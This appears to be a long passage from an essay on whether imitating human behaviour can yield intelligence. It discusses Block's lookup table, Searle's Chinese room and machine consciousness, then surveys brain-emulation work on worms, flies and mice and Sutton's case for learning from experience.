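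Block did not claim that anyone could build the table, which he estimated would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He argued that a definition has to hold in every logically possible case. A defender of the behavioural definition can add a condition that excludes the table. Pruss (2024) proposes limiting the machine's memory to within a factor of ten of a human's. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, requires that storage not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. But Block had foreseen this move and called it a surrender, because a limit on storage is a condition on what goes on inside the machine.

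Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, but replies that a test of behaviour can still reveal whether the inner condition holds, because a machine that obeys the laws of physics and keeps passing long tests cannot be relying on a table. A test can also show, to any desired level of confidence, that a system has a general capacity and was not just lucky. Suppose a system can handle at most half of all possible inputs. If a judge picks k inputs at random, the probability that the system gets more than three-quarters of them right is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The calculation assumes that the judge samples from the whole range of inputs, so it does not apply to interrogators who spend five minutes on small talk.

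So behaviour can be excellent evidence of intelligence without being what makes something intelligent. Anyone who shares Block's judgement that his machine isn't intelligent must drop the words "whatever goes on inside it" from premise (1). Supporters of the argument from prediction can repair it by adding "provided that it is not a giant table". Every language model meets this condition, because it has to fit in a data centre and Block's table would be far too big. Accepting the change doesn't imply that engineers must copy the brain.

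McDermott thinks even this concession is unnecessary. He asks where the table came from. If programmers wrote it by acting out every conversation, the thinking happened in their heads. But suppose scientists had a computer model of a mind, and an automatic procedure turned it into a table by working out every reply in advance. Programmers often speed up software by storing results that it would otherwise have to compute. McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, we should attribute them to the faster version too, so we cannot simply assume that the table has none. Levesque's two books give a reason to doubt this. A machine could in principle produce Book A by running Book B on every possible list, but a person who looks up totals in Book A is still not adding, because the adding was done when the book was produced.

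### Definitions that require a certain process

Block excluded one kind of process. Some researchers go further and list the processes that a system must have. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, define true intelligence by six components, taken from research on human cognition and on complex systems that organise themselves:

- embodied sensory fusion, which combines information from different senses;
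- core directives, the built-in aims under which the system operates and which shape how it organises what it learns;
- dynamic schemata creation, the building and revising of structures of knowledge;
- a multi-expert architecture, with many closely connected specialised parts;
- an orchestration layer that coordinates them;
- interconnectedness, which is supposed to emerge from the rest.

They offer ways to assess the first five but have no independent measure of the sixth. They grade systems on five levels by how many of these features each has, and leave open whether even the top level is enough for true intelligence.

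They say a system mimics a capacity if it produces the outward signs of that capacity without the mechanism people ordinarily think is required. Whether a machine is mimicking therefore depends on its architecture, not on whether it has experiences. Their definition is about human-like intelligence, which means thinking the way people do, not human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do.

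An obvious objection is that this definition makes human features part of the meaning of intelligence. Block's Martians could match people in conversation, trade and science and still fail to meet the definition if their minds lacked an orchestration layer. Subasioglu and Subasioglu acknowledge that their definition is a stipulation, and say that readers should treat the label "true intelligence" as "a flag planted in contested territory". A stipulation can be useful, but it can't show that a machine without these components lacks intelligence in the sense most people care about. Including the components would need some other justification, such as a finding that no system could match people's abilities without them. In that case, a definition based on capability would pick out the same systems.

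Subasioglu and Subasioglu prefer a process definition partly because a definition in terms of performance gives researchers no guidance on what to build. This is true, but it is not a fault in a definition. Doctors can define a cure for malaria by its effect on patients without knowing which drug will have that effect.

Their other reason is that a benchmark score mixes the ability to acquire and use knowledge with the amount of knowledge a system already has. Intelligence has more to do with the ability, which is why we don't think an adult unintelligent for failing to answer questions on an unfamiliar subject. A model may fail a benchmark because it lacks the ability or because its training data left out the subject, and it may succeed because the data included the test questions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer general intelligence from test results. But, as with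 misplaced confidence, the remedy is a better test of behaviour, in this case one that measures how quickly and how well a system learns something new.

### The Chinese room

Some critics concede that machines may have every human ability, but deny that the machines would understand anything or be conscious, meaning that it would feel like something to be one. Neither claim is about intelligence as premise (1) defines it, and the two claims also differ from each other. A person can understand a sentence without any special feeling, and a newborn presumably feels hunger without understanding the word.

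The best-known argument about understanding is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind, which he called weak AI. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people would answer no, although this is not stated in the story. Schank's program could give such answers because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

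Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which to him is "just so many meaningless squiggles". The people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, but he doesn't know this. He also has rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing back other symbols. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he does so by understanding them. Searle concluded that following a program cannot be enough for understanding, because he could follow any program without knowing what a single symbol meant. The same would be true of a computer running the program, whatever language the stories were in.

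One popular reply is that Searle is only a part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be a part of him, and since he would still not understand Chinese, neither could it. This does not quite follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a singer is left-handed but the choir is not. Searle also thought it absurd that adding bits of paper to a man could produce understanding. He objected that his critics' only reason to believe in a second mind was that the answers were good, when the dispute was about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

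Levesque objects to a different step, arguing that whether someone who memorised the book would know Chinese depends on the book. They would learn Chinese from a good English–Chinese manual with instructions to translate each question, think of an answer and translate it back. They would not learn it from a table like Book A, but no such book can exist. Levesque suspects that anyone who memorised a real book good enough for answering questions in Chinese would learn the language, just as a reader of Book B learns to add.

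The comparison works better for ability than for understanding in Searle's sense. Suppose that Book B used squiggles in place of digits. Someone who had learned it would be able to add any list of numbers without knowing that the squiggles stood for quantities. Searle's complaint was that the man in the Chinese room doesn't know what the symbols stand for. Since Searle stipulated that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, his argument doesn't limit what a machine can do. At most, it shows that a machine with every human ability could lack understanding in his sense.

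Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of the symbols he handled would come from the camera and others would drive the motors, but he would not know that and would understand no more than before.

### Would a perfect brain simulation understand?

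Searle also considered a reply from researchers at Berkeley and MIT. They imagined a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story and answering the questions, rather than one that uses stored information about restaurants. They argued that anyone who denies that this machine understands the story would also have to deny that the Chinese speaker does.

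Searle remarked that this was a strange suggestion from a supporter of strong AI, since the whole idea had been that nobody needs to know how the brain works to know how the mind works. He then imagined that the man in the room, instead of shuffling symbols, operates a huge system of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the rules specify which valves to open and close. The answers come out in good Chinese. The man understands nothing, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes do, or the man and the pipes together. In his view the simulation copies "the wrong things about the brain", reproducing the pattern in which the neurons fire but not their power to produce a mind. He saw no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand, since a computer simulation of a rainstorm gets nobody wet and one of photosynthesis makes no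 sugar.

If Searle is right, a perfect simulation of the clerk's brain would understand no more than a machine that has learned to predict what the clerk would write. His argument applies to every program, so it gives no reason to prefer modelling the brain to imitating behaviour. Searle did accept that some machines can think. He thought that people are such machines, that an artificial nervous system enough like ours would think too, and that Martians might think using different chemistry. But he insisted that the builders of a thinking machine would have to duplicate what the brain does physically, and that describing it in a program would not be enough.

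Block had a similar worry about simulations in 1981. He imagined a robot whose computer uses a description of your psychological mechanisms to deduce what you would say next. The robot seemed to him to simulate your thinking without having any thoughts. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this conclusion went too far.

Searle's usual opponents are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury tends to cause and that then causes distress and attempts to escape. On this view, it doesn't matter what the state is made of. Functionalists can answer the point about rainstorms by arguing that thinking is more like addition. A person or machine that works through Book B gets a real total, not a simulated one. Searle replied that an adding machine that prints "4" doesn't know that the symbol means four, or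 that it means anything. His reply depends on the earlier distinction between having an ability and knowing what the symbols stand for.

David Chalmers has tried to extend the functionalist view to consciousness, in work that Harnad (2012) quotes and criticises in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*. Chalmers accepts that most things depend on more than the pattern of causes and effects among their parts. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with metal while preserving that pattern, the stomach would at some point stop digesting. He thinks the mind is an exception. Suppose two systems, one made of neurons and one of silicon, had the same causal pattern but different experiences. Someone could then turn the first into the second in small steps. The person's beliefs and tendencies to act would stay the same throughout, because these depend only on the pattern, so the person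 could not notice any change. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that someone's experience could change or vanish without their noticing, so he concludes that the two systems must have the same experience.

Harnad replies that a simulated furnace cannot heat a house, no matter how exactly it copies the causes and effects in a real one. This is obvious because anyone can measure heat, whereas only the thinker can observe thinking. He also argues that Chalmers's example assumes its result. If the two systems must behave identically, the person will never report a change, whether or not there is one. Harnad claims that a mind may require some physical property that no program has, but not that only neurons can produce one.

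Harnad's objection seems to stop the example from being a proof. But if, as the objection implies, experience could disappear while every judgement about it stayed the same, people's sincere reports of their own experience would be much weaker evidence than we normally take them to be.

Even if Chalmers is right, his argument applies only to simulations, because it depends on the two systems having the same pattern of causes inside. A machine that imitates a person may have a completely different pattern. A functionalist can therefore agree with Block that the table has no mind, because nothing in its single search step plays the role of a belief or a desire. A functionalist would want to know how a language model works before deciding whether it has a mind.

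### Systems built to copy the signs of a mind

Searle treated imitators and simulations alike, but a more recent argument distinguishes them by why they behave as they do. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that if we met aliens whose behaviour was as sophisticated as ours, we should assume they were conscious. Otherwise, humans would be implausibly lucky to have consciousness when similar beings elsewhere did not. But they think this assumption no longer holds when a system has been designed to mimic the superficial features we associate with consciousness. They put many current and near-future robots in this class, and in *New in Draft* Schwitzgebel applies the argument to language models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

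Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that an unfamiliar kind of being is conscious, and that a conscious one would certainly talk about its feelings. If only one unconscious alien in a hundred would talk that way, hearing an alien do so should raise your estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92 per cent. A machine trained on human text would probably talk that way whether or not it was conscious, just as it would sound thoughtful whether or not it was doing much thinking. If an unconscious machine had a 90 per cent chance of talking about feelings, hearing a machine do so should raise your estimate only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 11 per cent. Such talk is therefore almost no evidence that the machine is conscious, though it could be.

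This reasoning has little force against a brain simulation. Its builders copy the neurons and how they affect one another, and nobody trains the simulation to talk about its feelings. If it does, the talk comes from a copy of whatever makes people talk about theirs. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say their argument applies only to artificial intelligence built on mimicry, and they count mimics that go on to evolve independently of the species they copied as an intermediate case. A language model that reinforcement learning has changed a great deal may be in a similar position, since some of its behaviour no longer comes from copying people.

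Their argument concerns evidence and does not imply that machines can never be conscious. It is compatible with a mimic being conscious and with a brain simulation not being conscious. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, they defend the view that consciousness is possible in beings made of substantially different materials, against critics who include Block. UC Riverside (2026) reports that the two take no firm position on artificial intelligence and lean in different directions.

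*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) takes the opposite view, extending to consciousness the argument that Chen and colleagues made about understanding. If a machine were indistinguishable from a person in every interaction, then to be consistent we would have to either grant that it was conscious or suspend judgement about other people too. On this view, any reason for treating the two differently must come from outside the interaction, and is therefore a metaphysical commitment. But Maudlin's point about how an answer was produced applies here too. The reason may be an ordinary fact, such as that other people have brains like ours and that nobody built them to pass for conscious.

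Mimicry is a much better reason to doubt that a machine is conscious than to doubt that it is intelligent. Block himself observed that a perfect actor could pretend to be in pain, but that it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being so, which is why he needed an example as extravagant as his table. A machine may print "I am in pain" without being in pain, but if it works out that the stone will fall for five seconds, it has solved the problem, even if its makers only wanted it to sound like a physicist.

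## The case for modelling the brain, and how far brain models have got

The brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so some researchers think copying it is the surest way to build another. They can accept premise (1), which defines intelligence by capability, but they doubt premise (2), because a record of someone's behaviour may not contain enough information to reproduce how that person would behave in new situations.

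*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the doubt with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas a working copy of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

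This is a strong argument against recovering a particular person from their writing, but a weaker one against premise (2), since general intelligence does not require anyone's childhood memories. A predictor can learn the formula behind the professor's "five seconds" from the thousands of people who have used it.

Brain emulation means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Its greater attraction is that it needs no theory of thought. If engineers copied the parts of a brain well enough and ran the copy, it should solve problems as well as the original did, even if nobody could explain how. Searle denied that such a copy would understand anything, but he did not claim that it would behave differently. Engineers would still need to know which details to copy, and neuroscientists do not yet know which ones matter. Besides neurons and their connections,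 the candidates include hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, and the way signalling molecules diffuse.

### What a brain model contains

A neuron receives signals from other neurons, which raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, or spike, which affects the neurons it connects to. The simplest common description of this is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used for the fruit fly in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). In their version, two equations govern neuron i between spikes:

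dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, V₀ is the level it returns to without input (−52 millivolts), and gᵢ is the input now acting on the neuron, also in millivolts. The constant T, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds to input and leaks away afterwards, while τ, 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When another neuron j spikes, gᵢ jumps by wⱼᵢ after 1.8 milliseconds. If vᵢ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron i spikes. Its voltage then drops back to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

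The strength of the connection from j to i is

wⱼᵢ = sⱼ · nⱼᵢ · W,

where nⱼᵢ is the number of synapses (contact points) from j to i, and W is the effect of one synapse, 0.275 millivolts. The sign sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. Suppose j excites i through 100 synapses. A spike from j then adds 27.5 millivolts to gᵢ, but this input fades faster than the membrane responds, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, to −47.7, before leaking away. Neuron i stays silent. If two such spikes arrived together, they would take it past the threshold.

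The numbers nⱼᵢ come from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The signs are harder to get. Software can estimate from a synapse's appearance which chemical it releases, but in flies glutamate, a common one, can either excite or inhibit. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they tried the opposite assumption, their model no longer reproduced the suppression of feeding by bitter tastes seen in real flies.

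As Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a connectome also omits the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Shiu and colleagues therefore gave every neuron the same constants.

A full model would need three more things. The first is a set of rules for how connections change, because wⱼᵢ is fixed in the equations above and so the model cannot learn. A common rule strengthens a connection when neuron j fires just before neuron i and weakens it when the order is reversed. The second is chemical signalling beyond the synapse, by molecules that can alter how whole groups of neurons respond for seconds or hours. The third is a body, which turns neural activity into movement and supplies the resulting sensations. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes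 a 2026 map that joins the fly's nervous system to the rest of its body. The map suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour, so a model of the brain alone would leave out some of that control.

### Theory, measurements and computing power

The remark that nobody has a mathematical model of the human brain could mean that scientists have no theory of how it thinks, that they lack the measurements to fill in the equations, or that no computer could run the model. Emulation is meant to avoid only the first of these problems, and it still needs a theory of the brain's parts that is good enough for builders to know what they can safely leave out.

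Computing power is the smallest obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which one modern graphics chip can manage, and one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. Researchers have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of chips, but these were tests of the hardware, since nobody had the data to make the networks match any actual person's brain.

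Measurements are the main problem, as the figures in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey show.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, several times | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
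| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Small local samples |

Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while being able to tell each neuron apart. Most of the largest recordings track calcium levels, which change too slowly to reveal every spike. Passive recording also may not be enough to determine a model's constants, because different values can often produce the same activity. To choose between them, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes.

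Wiring maps are likely to improve faster than recordings, because researchers can image dead tissue slowly but have to record a living brain while it is active. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to measure everything in small animals first, learn from them how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and apply the method to larger brains that nobody can record in full. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away".

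### Copying the learning algorithms instead

Researchers can take the brain as a guide without copying it neuron by neuron. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the brain's learning algorithms, the rules by which it turns experience into knowledge and skill, are a more promising target. These may be far simpler than the adult brain they produce. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. The genome is too small to specify each synapse, so much of the wiring must result from general rules of growth and learning.

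This approach gives up the main advantage of emulation, which is that people could copy a brain without understanding how it works. Anyone who wants to build the brain's learning algorithms must first work out what they are. The resulting machine would also start out knowing very little, so it would have to learn from experience. Byrnes and the defenders of prediction disagree most about this learning.

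Mineault notes that fly brains have much the same wiring from one fly to the next, and that the wiring largely determines what the circuits do. In the mammalian cortex, what the circuits do depends more on learning. A method that predicts a fly's behaviour from its connectome might therefore do much worse with people.

### Why the worm is still unfinished

John White and colleagues published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a simulation that does everything the worm does. Mapping the wiring took fifteen years, because their computer was too weak and they had to trace neurons by hand, with coloured pens on printed photographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which link cells electrically.

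The wiring was only one of the things a simulation needed, though sceptics often cite the worm as a reason to give up on emulation. The diagram did not show how strong the connections were, or which were excitatory or inhibitory. Few of the worm's neurons seem to spike. Its motor neurons probably signal by gradual changes in voltage, so the integrate-and-fire equations would misdescribe them. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act at a distance from the neuron that releases them. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and others (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because some travelled outside the synapses.

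Suitable recordings hardly existed when the first simulations began, and they remain short. One of the larger collections covers about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, each recorded for 16 minutes at fewer than two measurements a second. OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, had to use many constants from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but it does not yet learn or find its way by smell and temperature as real worms do. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, has some basic sensory processing and reproduces the animal's zigzag movement.

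The worm's wiring diagram has not been enough to simulate it, and it is still unknown whether a simulation with all the missing measurements would work. Research on the fruit fly has given more encouraging results on the narrower question of how much one can predict from wiring alone.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

Shiu and colleagues' model has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, taken from a connectome of an adult female fly. They tuned only one number, W. They chose the value at which stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made the motor neuron MN9 fire at roughly 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. Everything else came from the connectome, predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and earlier measurements of fly neurons.

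They then activated or silenced neurons in the model and in living flies, using light to control genetically modified neurons in the flies. The model agreed with the flies on 91 per cent of 164 predictions. This slightly overstates how well the model predicts, because 106 of the predictions were about whether activating a certain type of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, and only 14 of the types did. The model was right about 101 of these, but always answering "no" would have been right about 92. On the remaining predictions, the model was right 84 per cent of the time.

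Some of those predictions were hard to guess. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and that bitter-sensing neurons would suppress it even then. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons on the antennae connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the grooming neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The model suggests that this is because the second group also excites other neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron.

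To check that the wiring was responsible, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random among the neurons. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run with the true strengths, but in only one run out of 100 with shuffled strengths.

The model's failures are consistent with what it leaves out. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model does not predict this. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, and every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. The model also fails with Usnea, a neuron that appears to rely on neuropeptides, which the model omits.

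This is much better evidence for simulation than a realistic video would be, because the model's behaviour followed from its wiring and nobody trained it to reproduce what flies do. But feeding and grooming are close to reflexes. A model with fixed connections and no hunger or memory can't show whether the same method would capture behaviour that depends on what an animal has learned.

### The uploaded fly and the digital sphinx

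In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and began to eat. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company described it as an emulation with more than 125,000 neurons. Eon's chief executive went further, writing "We’ve uploaded a fruit fly". According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, neuroscientists quickly asked for data. They wanted to know whether the model showed known signs of working memory, and how it controlled a body when it seemed to have nothing like a spinal cord. Even Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, rejected the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and called for agreed definitions and tests of success.

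Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. It describes a brain that was mainly the model by Shiu and colleagues, and a body that was an existing simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the brain received sensations from the body and sent commands back. The commands came from a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from a fly's brain, and Eon's engineers set by hand how much each one affected speed or turning. Separate controllers, trained to imitate recordings of real flies, then moved the legs. The fly's visual system was running too, but its activity was somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour.

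Eon's fly was therefore partly a simulation and partly an imitation. The simulated brain helped decide when the fly would turn, groom or feed, but controllers trained on lifelike walking produced its gait. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, said any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who had become Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

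Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues tested a similar worry in *The digital sphinx* (2026) by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to the simulated body of a fly. Worms have no legs, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an additional network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a real fly, but the researchers call the result "biologically meaningless" because the trained network could produce good walking from whatever signals the worm model supplied.

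The sphinx does not discredit the original fly model, which stopped working when its connections were shuffled, as it should if the wiring matters. But it does show that a realistic gait is almost no evidence of a realistic brain if a trainable network sits between the two. The same caution applies to the demonstrations that followed the release of a male fly's connectome later in 2026. This map has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the body (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). Hobbyists soon used it to play video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not really use the connectome to turn sensation into action. The one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and failed on others. In more serious work, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body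 Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a whole fly connectome as the structure of a controller for a simulated body. The test there, too, is how much worse the controller does with the wrong wiring.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was "no use asking for the impossible", such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came close to producing this in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. They then cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices, which took 12 days of round-the-clock work, and spent about six months photographing them. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. It still falls short of Crick's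 example because the recordings cover only neurons that excite others, and people have checked only some of the wiring.

The rest of the mouse brain is about 500 times as large. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a complete map would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better software has since reduced the cost of correction to about that of the images, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. If this holds for a whole brain, the total would be hundreds of millions of dollars.

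### Predicting neurons without a theory of them

The same project also produced a very different model, described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network end to end to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to video. The network takes in the video and the mouse's gaze direction, pupil size and running speed, and outputs the expected activity of each neuron. It contains no connectome and no equations for individual neurons. Training reduced its log loss on the recorded activity.

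Wang and colleagues trained the central part of the network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the outer parts to new mice, using additional natural video. The hardest test used still images, drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving dots and patterned noise, none of which had appeared in training. The policy fitted to Pylyshyn's Morse code failed on this kind of change between training and test.

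They scored the predictions by their correlation with the recorded activity, adjusted for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. For drifting stripes, the typical score passed 0.55 after only 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, while a network trained from scratch on that mouse needed more than an hour to reach the same score. For neurons that respond much more to edges at one angle than at others, the model's estimate of that angle was typically within 4 degrees of the one measured in the mouse. A simple classifier, given the numbers the network had learned for each neuron, identified which of eleven anatomical types the neuron belonged to 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance.

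These results are encouraging for premise (2), because a network that learned only from neural activity made useful predictions about situations unlike those in its training. But a score of 0.55 is far from 1, and the model covers only part of the visual system of a mouse watching a screen with its head held still.

The network also does not necessarily work as the mouse's brain does. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined its internal units as a physiologist would examine neurons in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* In an early stage, they found a group of units that were active whatever the input, but they found no such separate group in the mouse. The final stage achieved its accuracy by combining many specialised features, which they consider biologically implausible. The middle stage, which retains information about recent input, was more like the cortex. They call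 the model a "partial digital twin".

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) compared eight networks trained on the same recordings from freely running mice. Two of them predicted neurons almost equally well, with scores of 0.527 and 0.533. But when the researchers used each network's internal activity to identify which of eight angles a striped pattern had, they were right 78 per cent of the time with one network and 61 per cent with the other. The two networks are close to being weakly equivalent without being strongly equivalent. Across all eight, better predictors tended to carry more usable information about angle and contrast, and their overall patterns of activity were more like those reported in mice. Accurate prediction seems to make a network's representations more like the brain's, but it doesn't guarantee that they match.

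As with the model of the clerk's neurons, whether these networks imitate or simulate depends on the level of description. The mouse network imitates neurons, because it calculates each neuron's response from the video, not from the activity of the neurons connected to it. A network that learned to predict each state of a whole brain from the state before would simulate that brain, even if nobody had written down how neurons work. Zanichelli and colleagues describe small versions for the worm by Simeon and others (2024), which were trained on recordings from 284 worms and predict the activity of the worm's neurons up to about 20 seconds ahead.

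End-to-end prediction and brain modelling can therefore be combined. Someone who likes the argument from prediction but thinks text records too little could apply the same argument to brain recordings. But while people have written an enormous amount of text, recordings of individual human neurons come from tiny regions in a few patients.

### What would show that a brain model is necessary

A successful human emulation would show that copying the brain is enough for general intelligence, but not that it is necessary. To show that it is necessary, researchers would have to find an ability that systems trained on behaviour keep failing to acquire, however much data and training they get, and that appears once some feature of the brain is added. They would also need a control like the one Shiu and colleagues used, in which the same system gets the same training with that feature scrambled.

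No brain model has come close to passing such a test. The best of them predict how flies feed and groom, how worms crawl and how a mouse's neurons respond to pictures, while systems with no model of the brain already write programs and prove theorems. The ability those systems most plausibly lack is lasting learning, which GPT-5 lacked in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. If lasting learning required some feature of the brain, that feature would more likely be a rule for how connections change than the wiring of any particular adult, and current connectomes do not record those rules.

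## The case that intelligence must come from experience

Some researchers think a system becomes intelligent by acting, seeing what happens and changing as a result, so copying people is the wrong goal even if a machine does it perfectly. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, defended this view in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's AI podcast.

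### Why Sutton thinks copying is the wrong target

Sutton uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". He thinks language models don't meet it because they learn what a person did in a given situation, not what will happen if they act. A model trained on the professor's transcript learns that the professor says "five seconds". Someone at the top of the shaft with a stone and a stopwatch can guess three seconds, drop the stone and discover the mistake.

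The stopwatch also gives the learner a standard of correctness, which Sutton calls ground truth. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can test what people have told it. Sutton argues that a language model has no such standard, because nothing makes one reply the right thing to say. Patel suggested that the model's goal is to predict the next token, but Sutton answered that this is not a real goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. The model also doesn't learn from a user's unexpected reply, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same during use.

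Sutton wants a system that learns all its life from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. It would have a policy for choosing actions, a sense of its current situation, a model of what its actions lead to, and a value function that predicts how well things will turn out. The value function lets the system learn without waiting for a distant reward. Suppose a chess player's value function estimates a 50 per cent chance of winning, and capturing a bishop raises the estimate to 60 per cent. The rise reinforces the capture before the game ends. Sutton invented this method, which he calls temporal difference learning.

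Sutton's objection to *perfect* copying seems to fail on McCarthy's definition. That is a capability definition, because achieving goals is something a system does. A machine that matched a person's behavior after every history would achieve as much as the person, by the proof for premise (3). It would also respond to surprises as the person does, since surprise changes how the person acts afterwards and the machine would match those actions. Sutton says that a system without goals is only a "behaving system", which suggests that he thinks intelligence also requires something inside the system. His objection is more persuasive for the copies that engineers can train, which may reproduce what people know without reproducing how they learn.

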